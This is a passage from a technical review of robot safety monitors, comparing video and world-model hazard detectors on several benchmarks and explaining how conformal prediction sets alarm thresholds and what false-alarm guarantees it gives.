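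The 33 healthcare clips and 46 industrial clips are synthetic. For the industrial ones, the researchers used Kling, a video generator, to turn scenarios from Chinese safety animations into what looks like security-camera footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the strictest measure on 39% of the synthetic clips but only 16% of the 402 real ones. The difference partly reflects the kinds of accident involved, but the researchers also instructed the generator to show a clear build-up of danger, which real accidents often lack. The safe videos include no factories or care homes, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms there.

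The choice of clips may also favor the models. Zhao and colleagues kept a candidate clip only if two models agreed that its accident was predictable and avoidable, which removed about 70% of the candidates. One of those two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later came first in the test.

### Robots as the source of danger

The accidents in *PaSBench-Video* come mostly from people and cars. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 438 clips of household robots doing something dangerous, such as putting a sealed plastic container in a microwave. The clips come from either a video generator or a simulator, so none shows a real robot in a real home.

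Their time marks divide each hazard more finely. The intent onset is when the robot's action first heads toward danger. After the point of no return, harm is highly probable, and the deadline for a warning is 200 milliseconds before that point. The last mark is the impact. A warning between the intent onset and the deadline gets full credit, and one before the intent onset counts as premature. The 200 milliseconds would be enough for the 150-millisecond reaction time in the earlier braking example, but not for a VLM that takes several seconds to answer.

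| Monitor | Premature | In time | After the deadline but before impact | Missed, or warned after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |

InternVL3.5-8B, a fairly small open model, had the best overall score of the 17 systems tested, yet more than half of its warnings came before the robot had done anything suspicious. Qwen3-VL-4B gave few premature warnings because it rarely warned in time. The boundary between premature and timely warnings is uncertain, since two people who marked the same clips independently placed intent onset 1.1 seconds apart on average. Pu and colleagues had 238 clips relabeled to settle disagreements about times and categories.

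Every clip in the benchmark contains a hazard. A premature warning is a kind of false alarm, but it comes shortly before a real hazard, in a scene that the researchers designed to go wrong. The premature share therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a household robot safely folding towels all evening. Pu and colleagues call some of these shares false-alarm rates, although the benchmark has no safe clips on which to measure one.

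### A fast model and a slow one

HD-Guard, the monitor that Pu and colleagues built, divides the work between two models. The fast one has 9 billion parameters and sorts each frame into green, yellow or red:

- Green means that the robot is still or moving in free space. The monitor then checks one frame a second.
- Yellow means a possible hazard. The monitor checks five frames a second and sends recent frames to a larger model, which reasons about the objects, the motion and the physics before it answers.
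- Red means contact within half a second, or visible fire, smoke or spilling. The robot stops at once, even if the larger model is still working.

The plan makes sense if most frames are green. But under the prompt's rules, a frame is yellow whenever the robot is within 50 centimeters of any object, is holding something, or is near a stove. Every frame of a robot carrying soup through a kitchen would be yellow, so the larger model would have to run almost continuously.

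HD-Guard scored 24.9 out of 100, compared with 18.0 for its fast model alone and 28.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. Its average delay was 3.10 seconds, about half the 6.25 seconds of another large model that Pu and colleagues tested. They describe this as suitable for real-time use, but a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 3.1 meters in that time. A rule that stops the robot half a second before contact can't work with a three-second delay.

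Pu and colleagues reply that HD-Guard tends to warn about 2.4 seconds early, which offsets much of the delay. The early warnings help only if they come in the clips where the delay matters. HD-Guard flagged 87% of the clips at some point but only 68% before impact, so in roughly one clip in five its only warning came after the harm had begun.

In the microwave example, GPT-5.1 described the robot placing the container gently and classified the action as safe. HD-Guard's larger, slower model identified that heating a sealed container can make it explode, but it issued the warning 1.9 seconds after the marked point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the accident was probably still preventable because heating takes time. That is plausible, but it implies that the point of no return was marked too early. For hazards that develop this slowly, a delay of a few seconds does little harm.

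### Results from newer models

Neither benchmark paper covers GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026. Shan and colleagues tested late-2026 VLMs on the 300 questions in *WAtcher*, but each question is about a single action chunk rather than a stretch of video.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026) reports that VLMs seldom recognized an unsafe state when it occurred, but several configurations warned before a large proportion of unsafe events. The suggested explanation is that the picture often blurs, or something blocks the view, at the moment of contact. Early warnings are more useful, provided the monitor doesn't also warn when no hazard is coming. In *PaSBench-Video*, Gemini 3.1 Pro warned before nearly every accident, but largely because it warned in nearly every video.

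Recognizing a hazard also doesn't guarantee a safe response. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) puts models in control of a simulated robot in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one example, GPT-6 Astra recognized a risk but did not control the robot safely. A monitor that could stop the robot itself would not rely on the controlling model to act on a risk it had recognized. The benchmark also has 12 safe scenes for identifying needless refusals, which is a useful but small check. A model that refused in none of them could still needlessly refuse in up to 22% of safe scenes.

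### Training on whole-video labels

The VLMs in these tests mostly worked without special training, but a smaller network trained for the job would be faster. To avoid labeling every frame, Gallego, Salanova and colleagues (2026) trained such a network in *TIMID* with one label per video, indicating whether the video contains a mistake.

The network gives each moment of a video a score. For a correct video, training pushes down the highest score, because every moment should look normal. For a video with a mistake, training pushes up the average of the highest scores, about one in every 32, without specifying which moments those should be. Over many videos, the high scores should settle on moments that occur only when something goes wrong.

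The mistakes here are errors in carrying out a task, not physical hazards. In one task, simulated robots must visit a green ball before a toy lion, so going to the lion first is a mistake even if each movement is correct. On this task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 42 for Gallego and colleagues' network and 12 for the vision-language model Qwen 2.5. On real kitchen videos of a robot arm, where the mistake was visible in a single action, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on the same data outscored the network, 51 to 40. The network processed each set of test videos in about a second, while Qwen 2.5 took between 1.5 and 8 hours.

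The order of actions also matters for hazards. Opening the gripper is dangerous before the pot reaches the table but safe afterward. The network needs examples of each mistake and must be retrained for each task. When Gallego and colleagues moved it from simulation to eight videos of real robots, its F1 score was only 27%, with 46% precision and 19% recall.

### The footage available for training and testing

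Real footage of robots endangering people is scarce, especially from workplaces. AI4Europe's *RoHuCAD* contains two eight-minute recordings of a workshop in which three people assemble electronic devices with a robot arm and a mobile robot. Three cameras recorded color and depth six times a second. The labels mark when a person enters the robot's working area, stands in the mobile robot's way, turns their back to a moving robot or looks at a phone.

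These labels describe risky behavior, not accidents, so they could be used to train a monitor to notice when someone isn't paying attention. But both recordings follow mostly the same scenario, and sixteen minutes is too short to measure the false alarm rate. A monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could still average 11 an hour. Sampieri and colleagues' workbench recordings are more useful for testing detection because they contain actual collisions.

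Researchers are filling the gap with generated video. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) uses 306 generated clips from *HomeSafe-Bench* and 1,200 from RoboShackles. A video generator made the RoboShackles clips from pictures of real robot arms, with 200 clips for each of six kinds of hazard, including fire, water and danger to hands. Generating footage of a burned hand is safe, but a monitor trained on it may learn how a video generator depicts danger rather than what real danger looks like. Real footage of robots working safely would be much easier to record than real hazards, but these collections contain very little of it.

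### What the picture leaves out

Even a perfect view of the scene doesn't show what the robot is about to do. *HazardArena* (2026) tests how much this matters by giving a vision-language model an image of the scene, a text describing the robot's instruction and planned interaction, or both. The model then decides whether to allow the planned action, such as inserting an object into an electrical outlet.

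| Input to Qwen3-VL-32B | Hazards caught | False alarms on safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 83% | 14% |
| Text only | 92% | 25% |
| Image only | 24% | 13% |

With only the image, the judge did little better than chance. Without text, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused every scene, safe or not. Adding the image to the text cut the larger model's false alarms by almost half but made it miss some hazards. Part of the text's advantage comes from its wording, because a description of the planned interaction can reveal the hazard. Unlike a single image, a video would show which way the arm is moving. But if the arm is still and the next chunk will swing the pot toward the child, no camera can record that movement before it starts.

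## Predicting the outcome of the robot's next action

The policy computes an action chunk before the arm moves, so a monitor can examine the chunk while there is still time to cancel it. The monitor can do this with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show if the robot carries out a given series of commands. If the next chunk would swing the pot toward the child, a good world model can produce a picture of the pot beside her while the real pot is still on the stove.

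### From proposed chunk to verdict

The policy in *WAtcher* already contains a world model. One part of the policy predicts video and another generates commands, and the monitor borrows the first part. In simulation, each check has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which take about 0.96 seconds to carry out.
2. The video part takes these commands as given and generates one small picture for each of the robot's three cameras, showing the scene at the end of the chunk. Shan and colleagues call these pictures imagined frames.
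3. The risk network, called Safe-Guard, takes in the current images, the imagined frames, the joint positions and the commands. It outputs 17 risk scores between 0 and 1, one for each command and one for the chunk as a whole.
4. The highest of the 17 scores becomes the risk of the chunk and decides, as described earlier, whether the robot carries out the chunk or retreats.

The score for the whole chunk is meant to catch hazards that no single command reveals. Suppose the gripper holds the pot a little too loosely. Each of the 16 commands moves the pot only a few centimeters and might score below 0.2, but the pot will slip out by the end, so the whole chunk might score 0.7. When the researchers removed this score and retrained the network, the share of hazards it caught on their 300-question test fell from 94.3% to 91.7%.

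The imagined frames help most with objects that fall or lose their support. On a validation set, they raised balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 87.5% for these hazards, but only from 88.4% to 91.0% for unwanted contacts. The commands already specify where the arm will go, but not whether a mug will stay on its hook. Better frames would help further. Over all hazards, balanced accuracy was 84.9% without imagined frames, 89.7% with them, and 93.6% when the researchers substituted the simulator's own picture of the outcome.

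### How the researchers made the hazards

Because demonstrations rarely contain accidents, Shan and colleagues caused them on purpose. A program restored a moment from a successful demonstration, altered the next chunk of actions, and executed it, nearly always in simulation. This produced 25,434 labeled chunks, 7,392 of them risky.

| Kind of hazard | How the program caused it | Risky chunks |
|---|---|---|
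| Unwanted contact | Pushed too far into an object, aimed below the table surface, or drove both arms into an object | 3,282 |
| Lost support | Opened the gripper early, loosened it slightly, carried an object too fast or at a tilt, missed a hook, or knocked a mug off its support | 3,270 |
| General motion error | Shifted, sped up or delayed the commands, or repeated an old one | 714 |
| Sharp object near a living thing | Moved a knife toward a person's hand, or a sharp object toward a model animal | 126 |

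The labels come from physical events, so a chunk counted as safe if the program loosened the gripper but the object stayed put. The outcome also depends heavily on the scene. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran two fixed chunks in 20 arrangements of each of four scenes and recorded contact in 79 of the 160 runs.

The labeling rules count any contact that averages more than 1.25 newtons, about the weight of a small apple, over a 4-millisecond simulation step. The rules left 6.8% of the chunks ambiguous, so the researchers had GPT-6-Astra review those recordings and discarded the one-fifth that remained unclear. Two people labeled 300 random chunks from video, and their labels matched the final ones on 95.7%. Most of the discarded cases were gradual slips, which are among the hazards Safe-Guard misses most often, so leaving them out probably makes the data a little easier than reality.

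This mix is very different from what a monitor would encounter in use. In the data, 29% of the chunks are risky. When the policy chose its own chunks in later trials, 1.8% were hazardous, even though more than a quarter of unmonitored attempts at those tasks went wrong. The hazards in the data also come only from the robot's own movements. No person walks into the robot's path in any of the constructions, so the data contain nothing like the child running toward the table.

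### Results on recorded chunks

The blind set, the test set in the earlier base-rate example, came from the same generator as the training data. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy on it averaged 92.1% over three training runs. On four tasks missing from the training data, its balanced accuracy averaged 75.9%.

VLMs without special training did much worse than Safe-Guard, which averaged 94.2%. Of the ten that the researchers tested on the 300 questions, GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest at 73.0%, followed by GPT-6-Astra at 72.5% and Gemini 4 Argon at 70.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. In the knife questions, the safe and dangerous cuts used the same commands and differed only in where the person's hand was. Seven of the ten models flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts, so they were reacting to the knife rather than to the hand's position.

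The comparison favors Safe-Guard, which had trained on thousands of similar chunks, while the VLMs had to work out the motion from lists of numbers. Adding the imagined frames, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labeling rules and a few solved examples raised GPT-6-Astra's score to 81.0%. On 200 chunks from the four unfamiliar tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 74.4%, close to the 77.0% of an earlier version of Safe-Guard. It caught 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with Safe-Guard's 36, but raised false alarms on 27% of the safe chunks, compared with 9%. With the added inputs, the VLMs typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far too slow to check every one-second chunk before it runs.

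### Rejecting the same share of chunks at random

A monitor can appear to prevent hazards just by interrupting often, because a robot that keeps retreating has fewer chances to knock things over. To rule this out, Shan and colleagues compared Safe-Guard with a program that rejected the same share of chunks, 5.4%, at random. They also set the other monitors to reject that share. The policy performed four tasks in simulation: ordering blocks by size, passing a block between two arms, hanging a mug and stacking two blocks. The table combines the tidy and the randomized scenes.

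| Check before each chunk | Trials with a hazard, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Random rejection | 35 |
| Safe-Guard without imagined frames | 23 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 21 |
| Safe-Guard | 13 |
| Perfect detector of hazardous chunks | 5 |

Rejecting action chunks at random prevented four hazardous trials, few enough to be due to chance, while Safe-Guard prevented 26. Nearly all of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore comes from choosing the right chunks to reject. A perfect detector would still leave five hazardous trials, because some objects topple only after the chunk that placed them has ended.

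In a larger test of 400 randomized trials on the same tasks, 27.0% of trials were hazardous without a monitor, 15.3% with the ContactGuard-style monitor, and 10.8% with Safe-Guard at the same rejection rate. The policy completed its task in 81.3% of trials with Safe-Guard and 78.5% without it, so the retreats did not reduce task success.

### The hazards that remained

Shan and colleagues ran 400 trials with an earlier version of Safe-Guard, then used the simulator to replay every chunk the policy had proposed, including the rejected ones. That version left 39 hazardous trials instead of 43.

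| | Hazardous chunks | Safe chunks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 146 | 520 | 666 |
| Accepted | 32 | 9,238 | 9,270 |
| Total | 178 | 9,758 | 9,936 |

Safe-Guard caught 82% of the hazardous chunks and rejected 5.3% of the safe ones. Only 21.9% of its rejections were justified, compared with 20.5% for the later version. Both percentages would be lower in a home, where far fewer than 1.8% of chunks are hazardous.

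The 178 hazardous chunks came from only 105 trials, because the policy often proposed a similar chunk again after a retreat. A monitor can do little about this. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that scoring a policy's proposals cannot produce a good action that the policy never proposes. If every route the policy proposes passes over the child, the monitor can only keep the pot where it is.

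In 22 of the 39 hazardous trials, Safe-Guard had accepted the chunk that caused the harm. In another 12, an earlier chunk had already made the hazard inevitable, even if the robot then held still. Nine of those 12 involved an object that lost its support. Two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop, and the cause of the last three is unclear. Better scoring could prevent the first group of hazards, but preventing the second requires a monitor that predicts further ahead.

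### Staged hazards on a real arm

The researchers also set up three hazards for a real UR7e arm, with 20 arrangements of each. In the first, a bottle stood in the arm's path. In the second, a cup stood near the edge of the table. In the third, the researchers lowered the target of one chunk by 3 centimeters so that the gripper would hit the table. Observers who did not know which monitor was running counted the hazards from video and force readings. The researchers measured false alarms in another 60 runs with no hazard.

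| Check before each chunk | Hazards in 60 staged runs | False alarms in 60 control runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Safe-Guard without imagined frames | 13 | 4 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11 | 5 |
| Safe-Guard | 6 | 3 |

The robot also completed its task in 44 of the staged runs with Safe-Guard, compared with 18 without a monitor. With only 60 control runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

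Safe-Guard needed some data from this arm, so the researchers adapted it with 258 chunks that a person had checked. Without that step, 25 of the 60 staged runs ended in a hazard. A network trained on only the real chunks did about as badly, with 23. Combining simulated and real data worked well, so a team with a new robot might need only a few hundred real examples if it already has a large simulated set. However, the staged hazards were similar to those in the training data, and none involved a person or animal.

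### Checking a grasp before the gripper closes

The "ContactGuard-style" monitor in these tables is an adaptation that checks every chunk for hazards. The original *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts only whether a grasp will fail. It runs only when the policy's plan contains a command to close the gripper. Half a second before the gripper closes, a world model predicts the situation half a second after it closes. The prediction is a list of numbers summarizing the camera images, which a simple classifier converts into a probability of failure. The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds.

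Zheng and colleagues checked whether the monitor's alarms were right by having the robot pause for five seconds after each one and then continue with the grasp. This is a good way to test a monitor when the worst outcome is minor, such as a dropped pencil. In 200 attempts to grasp a cup, a box, a pencil or a towel, the monitor caught 82 of 94 failures (87%) and raised false alarms on 13 of 106 successful grasps (12%). It caught every failed grasp of the box but raised false alarms on a quarter of the successful ones. For the towel, it missed about a quarter of the failures and raised only one false alarm.

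The prediction adds information, since a classifier that used the predicted outcome had an AUROC of 90 to 97% on these tasks, compared with 83 to 86% for one that used only the current images. But the monitor runs only when the gripper is about to close, so it would check whether the robot is about to grasp the pot badly but would not run while the robot carries the soup past the child.

### Combining present and predicted trouble

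*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, either of which can raise an alarm. The first estimates from the current images whether the attempt is already failing. The second estimates whether it will be failing after the proposed commands, based on a prediction of how they will change the scene.

The two scores catch partly different failures. In one test with the VLA OpenVLA, the robot failed in 75 of 150 attempts. Both scores raised an alarm in 41 of the failures, only the prediction-based score did in 17, only the score based on current images did in 4, and neither did in 13. Together, the scores also raised false alarms in 21 of the 75 successful attempts. With another VLA, π0, the combination caught 51 of 60 failures and raised only 3 false alarms in 90 successes, so the balance between detected failures and false alarms depends heavily on the policy.

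Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 80.0% in simulation and 80.4% on real robots, averaged over all their tests. They recorded the alarms but never let them stop the robot, so the tests don't show how many failures the monitor would prevent.

Like the failure monitors described earlier, ReAP learns only from whether an attempt succeeded, so a hazard in a successful attempt counts as safe. In a failed attempt, the target score rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, regardless of when the trouble began.

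### What a geometric check adds

A geometric check like the one described earlier needs no training. Given the exact shapes of everything in the simulator, it caught 48% of the hazards in the blind set and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the safe chunks. On the validation set, its balanced accuracy was 90% for contacts but only 51% for lost support, about the same as guessing.

Adding the geometric check to Safe-Guard made little difference. At the same rejection rate, the two together left 36 hazardous trials out of 400, compared with 39 for Safe-Guard alone. On the real arm, where the check had to work from a depth camera, the check left three times as many hazards as Safe-Guard and raised three times as many false alarms. The check can still be useful because an engineer can work out why it rejected a chunk.

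| Monitor | What it predicts | When it runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | A contact, a drop or another listed event | Before every chunk | Hazards that develop after the chunk |
| ContactGuard | A failed grasp | Just before the gripper closes | Everything between grasps |
| ReAP | Failure of the task, now or soon | Throughout the attempt | Hazards in attempts that succeed |
| Geometric check | Overlap between the arm or its load and an object | Before every chunk | Slips, drops and objects missing from its map |

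### Looking further than a second

There is only weak evidence that predicting further ahead helps with hazards that develop slowly. Liu and colleagues tried horizons from 1 to 30 control steps with π0, and balanced accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 83.7%, with the longer horizons slightly worse. A longer prediction covers more of the outcome, but errors also have more time to build up.

Another approach is to keep each prediction short and combine the predictions over the whole attempt. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network that carries information forward from earlier predictions. Like ReAP, the monitor predicts failure rather than danger. Its balanced accuracy was 94% on tabletop tasks that took about 250 steps and 78% on household tasks that took more than 8,500. The household tasks also involved driving around a home, so length may not be the only reason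 for the drop.

When a child is three seconds from the pot's path, neither approach is enough. The policy has not yet generated the arm's actions that far ahead, and the world model would also have to predict what the child will do.

### When the prediction is wrong

Predicted frames can be poor even within one second. In an example from the real arm in *WAtcher*, they blur beyond about 0.3 seconds, yet Safe-Guard uses a frame 1.07 seconds ahead. By then, the example frames show at most the rough layout and the arm's position. Safe-Guard still left only 6 hazards with such frames, compared with 13 without them, so even blurry predictions seem to help.

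A clear picture of the wrong outcome is more dangerous, because it can make an unsafe action chunk look safe. In *WAtcher*, the same video component helps choose and check the action. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if this component cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose the hazardous chunk and the monitor may accept it. A separate world model would be more independent, but the one they tried had a lower balanced accuracy, 87.6% compared with 89.7%.

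One common safeguard is to train several predictors and distrust them when they disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors still agreed, but they were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If recent predictions have been wrong, their monitor allows for a wider range of possible outcomes and judges the action by the worst of them. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the monitor steered the car away in time. The same method could make a kitchen robot more careful if a full pot swings further than the world model predicted. The monitor needs time to detect errors, so it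 starts out cautious. But if the predictions have been good for ten minutes and the first bad one is the spill, the warning comes too late.

Unfamiliar tasks cause errors of a different kind, because the risk network may not recognize a hazard even if the frames show it. On four tasks missing from its training data, including lifting a pot, Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%. It caught 61.5% of the hazardous chunks, and 16.2% of its rejections were justified. New kinds of hazard are also difficult. When Shan and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested the network on it, the network caught 61.3% on average. It caught 78% of collisions with the table when its training included collisions with objects, but only 44% of gradual slips when its training included objects released too early.

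## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor described so far produces a score, and designers have to decide how high it must be before the robot reacts. They can't treat the score as a probability, because 0.7 rarely means a 70% chance of a hazard. The risk network in *WAtcher*, for example, was trained on data in which 29% of the chunks were risky, so its scores would probably overstate the risk in an ordinary kitchen. A common alternative is to record scores when nothing is wrong and set the threshold near the top of their range.

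### A threshold from safe episodes

Split conformal prediction turns this idea into a rule with a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the version for robot alarms:

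1. Run the finished monitor on n safe episodes that it did not see in training.
2. Write down the highest score in each episode, its peak.
3. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a target false-alarm rate a, calculate (n + 1)(1 − a), and round up to a whole number k.
5. Use the k-th lowest peak as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

Suppose a robot carries soup to the table 20 times without incident, and the peak scores from those runs, in order, are 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.39, 0.43, 0.48, 0.57 and 0.71. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, (20 + 1) × 0.9 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The 19th peak is 0.57, so the robot stops when a score goes above 0.57.

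| Target | Rank k | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 0.43 | 4/21 = 19.0% |
| 10% | 19 | 0.57 | 2/21 = 9.5% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.71 | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| 4% | 21 | None | 0%, because the monitor never raises an alarm |

The last column is based on the assumption that the next safe episode resembles the first 20. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all 21 peaks are sorted. It exceeds the 19th-lowest of the first 20 peaks only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2/21 chance.

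The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new episode. Without it, the rule would pick the 18th of the 20 peaks, 0.48, and the average false-alarm rate would be 3/21, or 14%, instead of the intended 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it treats its target as approximate.

The rule uses one peak per episode, so a burst of correlated errors, such as those caused by steam on the camera, affects only one of the n values.

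### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share a of new safe episodes will trigger any alarm. The average covers both the new episodes and the sets of calibration episodes the designers might have collected. The guarantee requires the calibration and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

This guarantee does not limit missed hazards. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds however bad the scores are. A monitor that produced random scores would meet a 10% false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of hazardous episodes of similar length.

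Precision is not guaranteed either, because it also depends on the detection rate and the base rate.

False alarms can also fall unevenly across homes. Suppose a tenth of the episodes take place in homes with small children, and the monitor raises a false alarm in every one of those but in none of the others. The overall rate is the promised 10%, but the robot never finishes a task in the homes with small children. The designers can instead calibrate separately for each type of home, but then they need a set of safe episodes from each type.

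Even within one home, the long-run false-alarm rate depends on which episodes are in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution. With 20 episodes and a 10% target, the rate lies between about 2% and 22% for nine calibration sets out of ten, and it exceeds 10% for 39% of sets. With 1,000 episodes, it typically lies between 8% and 12%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as a(1 − a)/(n + 2), where a is the target rate and n is the number of episodes, so halving the spread takes about four times as many episodes.

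The number of false alarms also varies by chance from day to day. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of the number of errors in a finite batch of new cases. For a robot that does 50 safe tasks in a day with a threshold calibrated on 20 episodes, this distribution gives an 8% chance of no false alarms and an 11% chance of ten or more. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the chance of ten or more falls to about 3%.

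A monitor can therefore miss its false-alarm target in many individual tests without contradicting the theory. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated monitors 14 times on simulated tasks, using 66 to 90 successful episodes each time, and tried several false-alarm targets. On new episodes of familiar tasks, the rule above met its target in only 57 to 71% of the runs. They warn that this can give a false sense of safety. The warning is fair, but with 78 episodes and a 10% target, the theory gives only about a two-in-three chance that the true false-alarm rate is below the target.

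Hazardous successes cause a further problem because the papers calibrate on successful episodes. If the pot passed over the child's head in the episode that peaked at 0.71, that episode does not belong in the list. Removing it leaves 19 peaks and lowers the threshold for a 10% target from 0.57 to 0.48, so mislabeling this one episode as safe would make the monitor noticeably less sensitive.

### Guaranteeing detection as well

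To guarantee a detection rate, designers also need examples of what the monitor should detect. Podolinsky and colleagues used a method called Learn then Test to evaluate 181 possible thresholds. For each one, the method counts the false alarms on successful episodes and the failures caught by the time they began. It keeps a threshold only if these counts show, with 90% confidence overall, that both rates meet their targets. If no threshold passes, the method doesn't return one.

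The method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In every run where it gave one, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On tasks missing from the calibration data, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for the ordinary rule.

With limits on both error rates, one can also calculate a minimum precision (the share of alarms that are correct), which came to 58 to 71%. About 58% of the episodes in this dataset were failures, so an alarm in every episode would have been right 58% of the time. If only one episode in 1,000 were a failure, the error limits that gave the 71% minimum would guarantee a precision of only about 0.2%.

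The method also needed 92 to 120 failed episodes per run. A simulator can supply that many, but nobody can collect 100 real episodes in which a robot spills something on a child.

### The price of rare false alarms

In the table above, the monitor could not raise any alarm at a 4% target, because the rule required the 21st peak and there were only 20. With n peaks, the target cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1). The next table applies this limit to a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, nearly all of them safe.

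| Target per episode | Safe episodes needed | Time to collect them | False alarms to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Less than a day | 5 a day |
| 5% | 19 | Less than a day | 5 every 2 days |
| 1% | 99 | 2 days | 1 every 2 days |
| 0.1% | 999 | 20 days | 1 every 20 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 200 days | 1 every 200 days |

In the last three rows, the recording time equals the interval between false alarms. With the minimum number of episodes, the threshold is the highest peak recorded so far, and a team that wants 200 days between false alarms must first record about 200 days of safe operation. Even then, about one time in 20, the true false-alarm rate will by chance be three or more times the target.

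Research papers mostly use the false-alarm rates at the top of the table. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a 10% target, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses 5%. These rates are reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but in the household they mean 900 to 1,800 interruptions a year. If one task in 1,000 is hazardous, the family hears 50 to 100 false alarms between hazards, which occur about every 20 days.

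At that base rate, a monitor that detects 90% of hazards would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% per episode for half of its alarms to be true. The team could collect the roughly 1,100 safe episodes needed to set a threshold for this rate in 22 days. Keeping the detection rate at 90% would be harder, because the threshold would be the highest peak score in those episodes, and many real hazards may well score below it. A stricter threshold helps only if the monitor separates safe and hazardous episodes well enough.

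### Thresholds that change during an episode

A single threshold has to clear the highest normal score in the whole episode, which can make it insensitive at times when scores are usually low. Many monitors, including SAFE and some versions of FIPER, therefore use a threshold that varies with time. Zhang and colleagues give the formula as

threshold at time t = average score at t + q × spread at t

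where the average and spread come from successful episodes. Suppose that two seconds into the soup task, scores average 0.10 with a spread of 0.02, and that after eight seconds, with the pot in motion, they average 0.40 with a spread of 0.10. If q is 2.5, the threshold is 0.15 at two seconds and 0.65 at eight. A score of 0.3 triggers an alarm early in the task but is normal later.

To find q, the designers calculate the most spreads above average that each calibration episode reached. They then set q to a high quantile of these maximums, using the rank rule if they want the guarantee. Because each episode again contributes only its maximum, the false-alarm limit applies to the whole episode.

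Calculating a separate quantile for each moment does not give this guarantee. If 5% of safe episodes exceed the threshold at each of 20 moments, and the errors are independent, 64% of safe episodes trigger an alarm at some point. When Römer and colleagues used separate thresholds in FIPER, it caught 91% of failures but interrupted 35% of successes. With a band that has the guarantee, it caught 72% of failures and interrupted 16% of successes.

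That is still above the target of 1 to 10%. The guarantee does not apply to the altered scenes in the tests. The real tasks had only 10 calibration episodes each, so the rank rule also can't support a target below 9% for them.

A time-varying threshold works only if the robot keeps to its usual schedule. If a fuller pot makes the robot move more slowly, it may still be lifting the pot when the threshold changes to the value set for reaching the table. For this reason, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold.

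### Waiting for more evidence

Designers can also reduce false alarms by triggering an alarm only when the score stays high. If an alarm requires three high scores in a row, they should calibrate the threshold for that rule rather than for single scores. For each moment in a safe episode, they take the lowest of the last three scores, and the highest of these values is the episode's peak. The resulting threshold is usually lower than one for single scores, which recovers some of the sensitivity lost by requiring three high scores.

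With one decision a second, waiting for a third consecutive high score delays the alarm by two seconds. At the closing speed of 2.6 m/s in the braking example, the robot and the person come 5.2 meters closer in that time.

Römer and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor's scores. When the monitor used only the current score, it raised false alarms in most successful attempts. Adding up the scores in a sliding window of recent steps greatly reduced false alarms and delayed the alarms only slightly. Adding up all scores since the start made some monitors more accurate but much slower to raise an alarm, mostly because failed attempts last longer.

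Seligmann and colleagues use a moving average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and takes 10% from the new score. They found that their comparison of successive plans needed this much smoothing because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes seven steps to pass 0.5.

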